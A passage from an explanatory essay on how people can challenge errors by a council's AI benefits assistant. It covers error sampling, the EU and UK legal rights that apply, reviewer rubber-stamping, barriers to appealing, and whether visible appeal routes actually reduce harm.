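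The assumptions behind the formula are doubtful too. If a doctor adds a test result during the appeal, the insurer's first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence it had. A reviewer may also uphold a bad denial. Appeals also miss mistaken approvals, because patients have no reason to appeal when an insurer approves something it should have refused. Successful appeals amount to about 0.6 per cent of all the requests the insurers decided.

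The council could avoid this problem by having officers recheck a random sample of the assistant's answers, including those nobody disputed. If they checked 200 and found ten mistakes, 5 per cent would be a fair first estimate of the error rate. The council could then use appeals to find serious errors and the people they have harmed, which appeals do well.

### Which legal rights apply?

European law gives people several rights to challenge automated decisions, but they depend on what the decision does to them.

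| Law | What it offers | Does it cover a chatbot's refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest certain fully automated decisions | Only if the refusal has a legal or similarly significant effect |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions | Only if the refusal amounts to such a decision |
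| Digital Services Act, Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Reasons, an internal complaint and outside dispute settlement for content moderation | Generally not |

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In the third, the law itself must provide suitable safeguards.

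A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a person approves every result without thinking. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A council whose officers almost always followed the assistant's figures might face a similar argument. But when a chatbot declines to explain a rule or write a letter, the user can usually get help elsewhere, so the effect will rarely be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. It could apply if the assistant were the only way to submit a claim and refused to accept one.

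Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but it gives them no right to a new decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The listed uses include deciding eligibility for essential public benefits. People will probably be unable to rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, because it depends on the Act's high-risk classification, which the Digital Omnibus postponed to that date for these uses.

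The Digital Services Act sets out the most detailed procedure. When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give reasons and allow the user at least six months to complain free of charge. It may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which cannot impose a binding settlement. Small companies are exempt from the complaint procedure. These rights concern what users post and whether they can keep their accounts. A private chatbot conversation is not published on a platform, and a refusal to answer does not remove anything the user has posted.

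The tenant lives in Britain, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that allow more automated decisions but keep the rights to be informed, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Her best protection is an older right, unrelated to AI, to ask the council to reconsider a housing benefit decision or to appeal to an independent tribunal, normally within a month.

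Benefit law may also help if the assistant's advice leads to an overpayment. A council generally cannot recover housing benefit it overpaid through its own official error, provided the claimant did not contribute to the error and could not reasonably have known that she was receiving too much. Whether wrong advice from an assistant counts as official error is arguable, but she would struggle to make the case without a record of what it told her. These rights apply to the council's decision about her benefit. If she never makes a claim because the assistant wrongly told her she wasn't entitled, there is no decision to appeal.

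### Will the reviewer simply agree with the system?

A right to human review does little good if the reviewer approves whatever is on the screen. Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through, and an officer with a long queue of appeals may be no more alert. But in an appeal, unlike a routine approval, the tenant has said what she thinks is wrong, so the officer can start with the disputed £400 instead of searching the whole form for a problem that may not exist.

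An officer could calculate the son's average wage from the payslips before seeing the assistant's figure, which would make that figure harder to copy. Someone other than the officer who first approved the claim should hear the appeal. The council could also plant test cases among the appeals, as it might among routine approvals.

Alfrink and colleagues add that human intervention can itself be biased and lead to worse results than automation, and they recommend comparing the results of both. If officers changed 30 of the assistant's decisions and a later check found that 12 of the changes were wrong, the council would need to train its officers as well as repair its software. A low reversal rate on its own would not show that officers were rubber-stamping, since the original decisions might have been right.

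### Who is able to appeal?

Appeals are hardest for people who may already be struggling. The tenant has to understand the letter, find her son's payslips and call during working hours to recover £20 a week. Someone who reads little English or is seriously ill may lose the same amount and never call. Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* examines the barriers that activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users face when they try to recover posts and accounts through automated appeals. Some of them can also lose income when they lose an account.

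Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that appeal procedures can shift the burden onto individuals. The measures they collect from earlier research include live contact with the people who decide, representation by third parties and collective challenges. A housing charity could bring one case for 40 tenants with irregular wages, and would be more likely than any one tenant to notice a pattern in the decisions. Publishing anonymised decisions would also show tenants that others had won on the same point.

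Vaccaro and colleagues held nine design workshops with 33 people from groups that social media moderation had harmed, among them artists, LGBTQ+ people and people of colour. The participants mainly proposed better representation in decision-making, better communication and more compassion towards users. Better representation would give people influence before a system makes a mistake, so they would not have to appeal afterwards.

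None of this entirely removes the burden of challenging a decision. The council can reduce it most by correcting errors for people who have not complained. Once officers learn from one appeal that the assistant misreads irregular wages, they can search for similar claims and pay what is owed without waiting for 40 separate calls.

### Does visible trust infrastructure raise confidence and lower risk?

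Codreanu predicts that visible trust infrastructure will increase users' confidence and reduce the organisation's risk. The experiments on appeals covered only one part of that infrastructure, so they are relevant to only part of the prediction.

The evidence on whether appeals increase confidence is mixed. The option of an appeal made Kim's bank seem fairer, but actual appeals did not improve people's trust in content moderation. Fairness is also different from confidence. The tenant might consider the council's procedure fair and still doubt the assistant's arithmetic, which would be sensible if the assistant often made mistakes that officers corrected.

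These experiments did not measure risk to the organisation at all, but a calculation with invented numbers shows what it would depend on. Suppose 1,000 tenants use the assistant and 50 receive an answer that would cost them £5,000 each. If 40 per cent of the 50 notice, half of those challenge the answer, and officers correct 80 per cent of the challenged answers in time, the procedure rescues eight people:

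50 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8

The appeal process corrects eight of the 50 wrong answers, preventing £40,000 of a possible £250,000 in losses. Perfect reviewers would correct only ten, because most of the 50 never reach a reviewer. If the council also used the eight cases to search its log, and found and corrected 30 of the other 42 answers, it would prevent £190,000 in losses. Most of that reduction would come from corrections to the system that tenants cannot see, rather than from the visible appeal process.

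Visible routes for challenging an AI system can also make an organisation look worse. A council that makes it easy to report errors will record more of them than one that hides its telephone number, even if their AI assistants are equally accurate. Managers who judged risk by the number of complaints would have a reason to make complaining harder.

A more serious worry is that procedures may reassure people even when they don't work. The loan experiment gives some support for this, since participants rated the process as fairer merely because an appeal existed. A link to an inbox that nobody reads might have had the same effect. The tenant could then rely on the assistant more than she should, believing that someone would correct any mistake.

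The council could counter this by publishing how long appeals take, how many change the result, how much money it has repaid, and how many errors officers find in random samples. An outside auditor would need to check the figures, because the council has an incentive to make itself look good.

Researchers could test Codreanu's prediction by varying visibility and correction independently. Half of the tenants would see a prominent account of the council's checks and appeals, while the rest would find the same rights in the small print. Within each half, officers would look for and correct mistakes in a random selection of claims. The researchers would then compare tenants' confidence with the share of wrong payments that the council corrected. If confidence rose with the prominent notice but not with the corrections, this would suggest that the notice reassured tenants without protecting them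 from mistakes.
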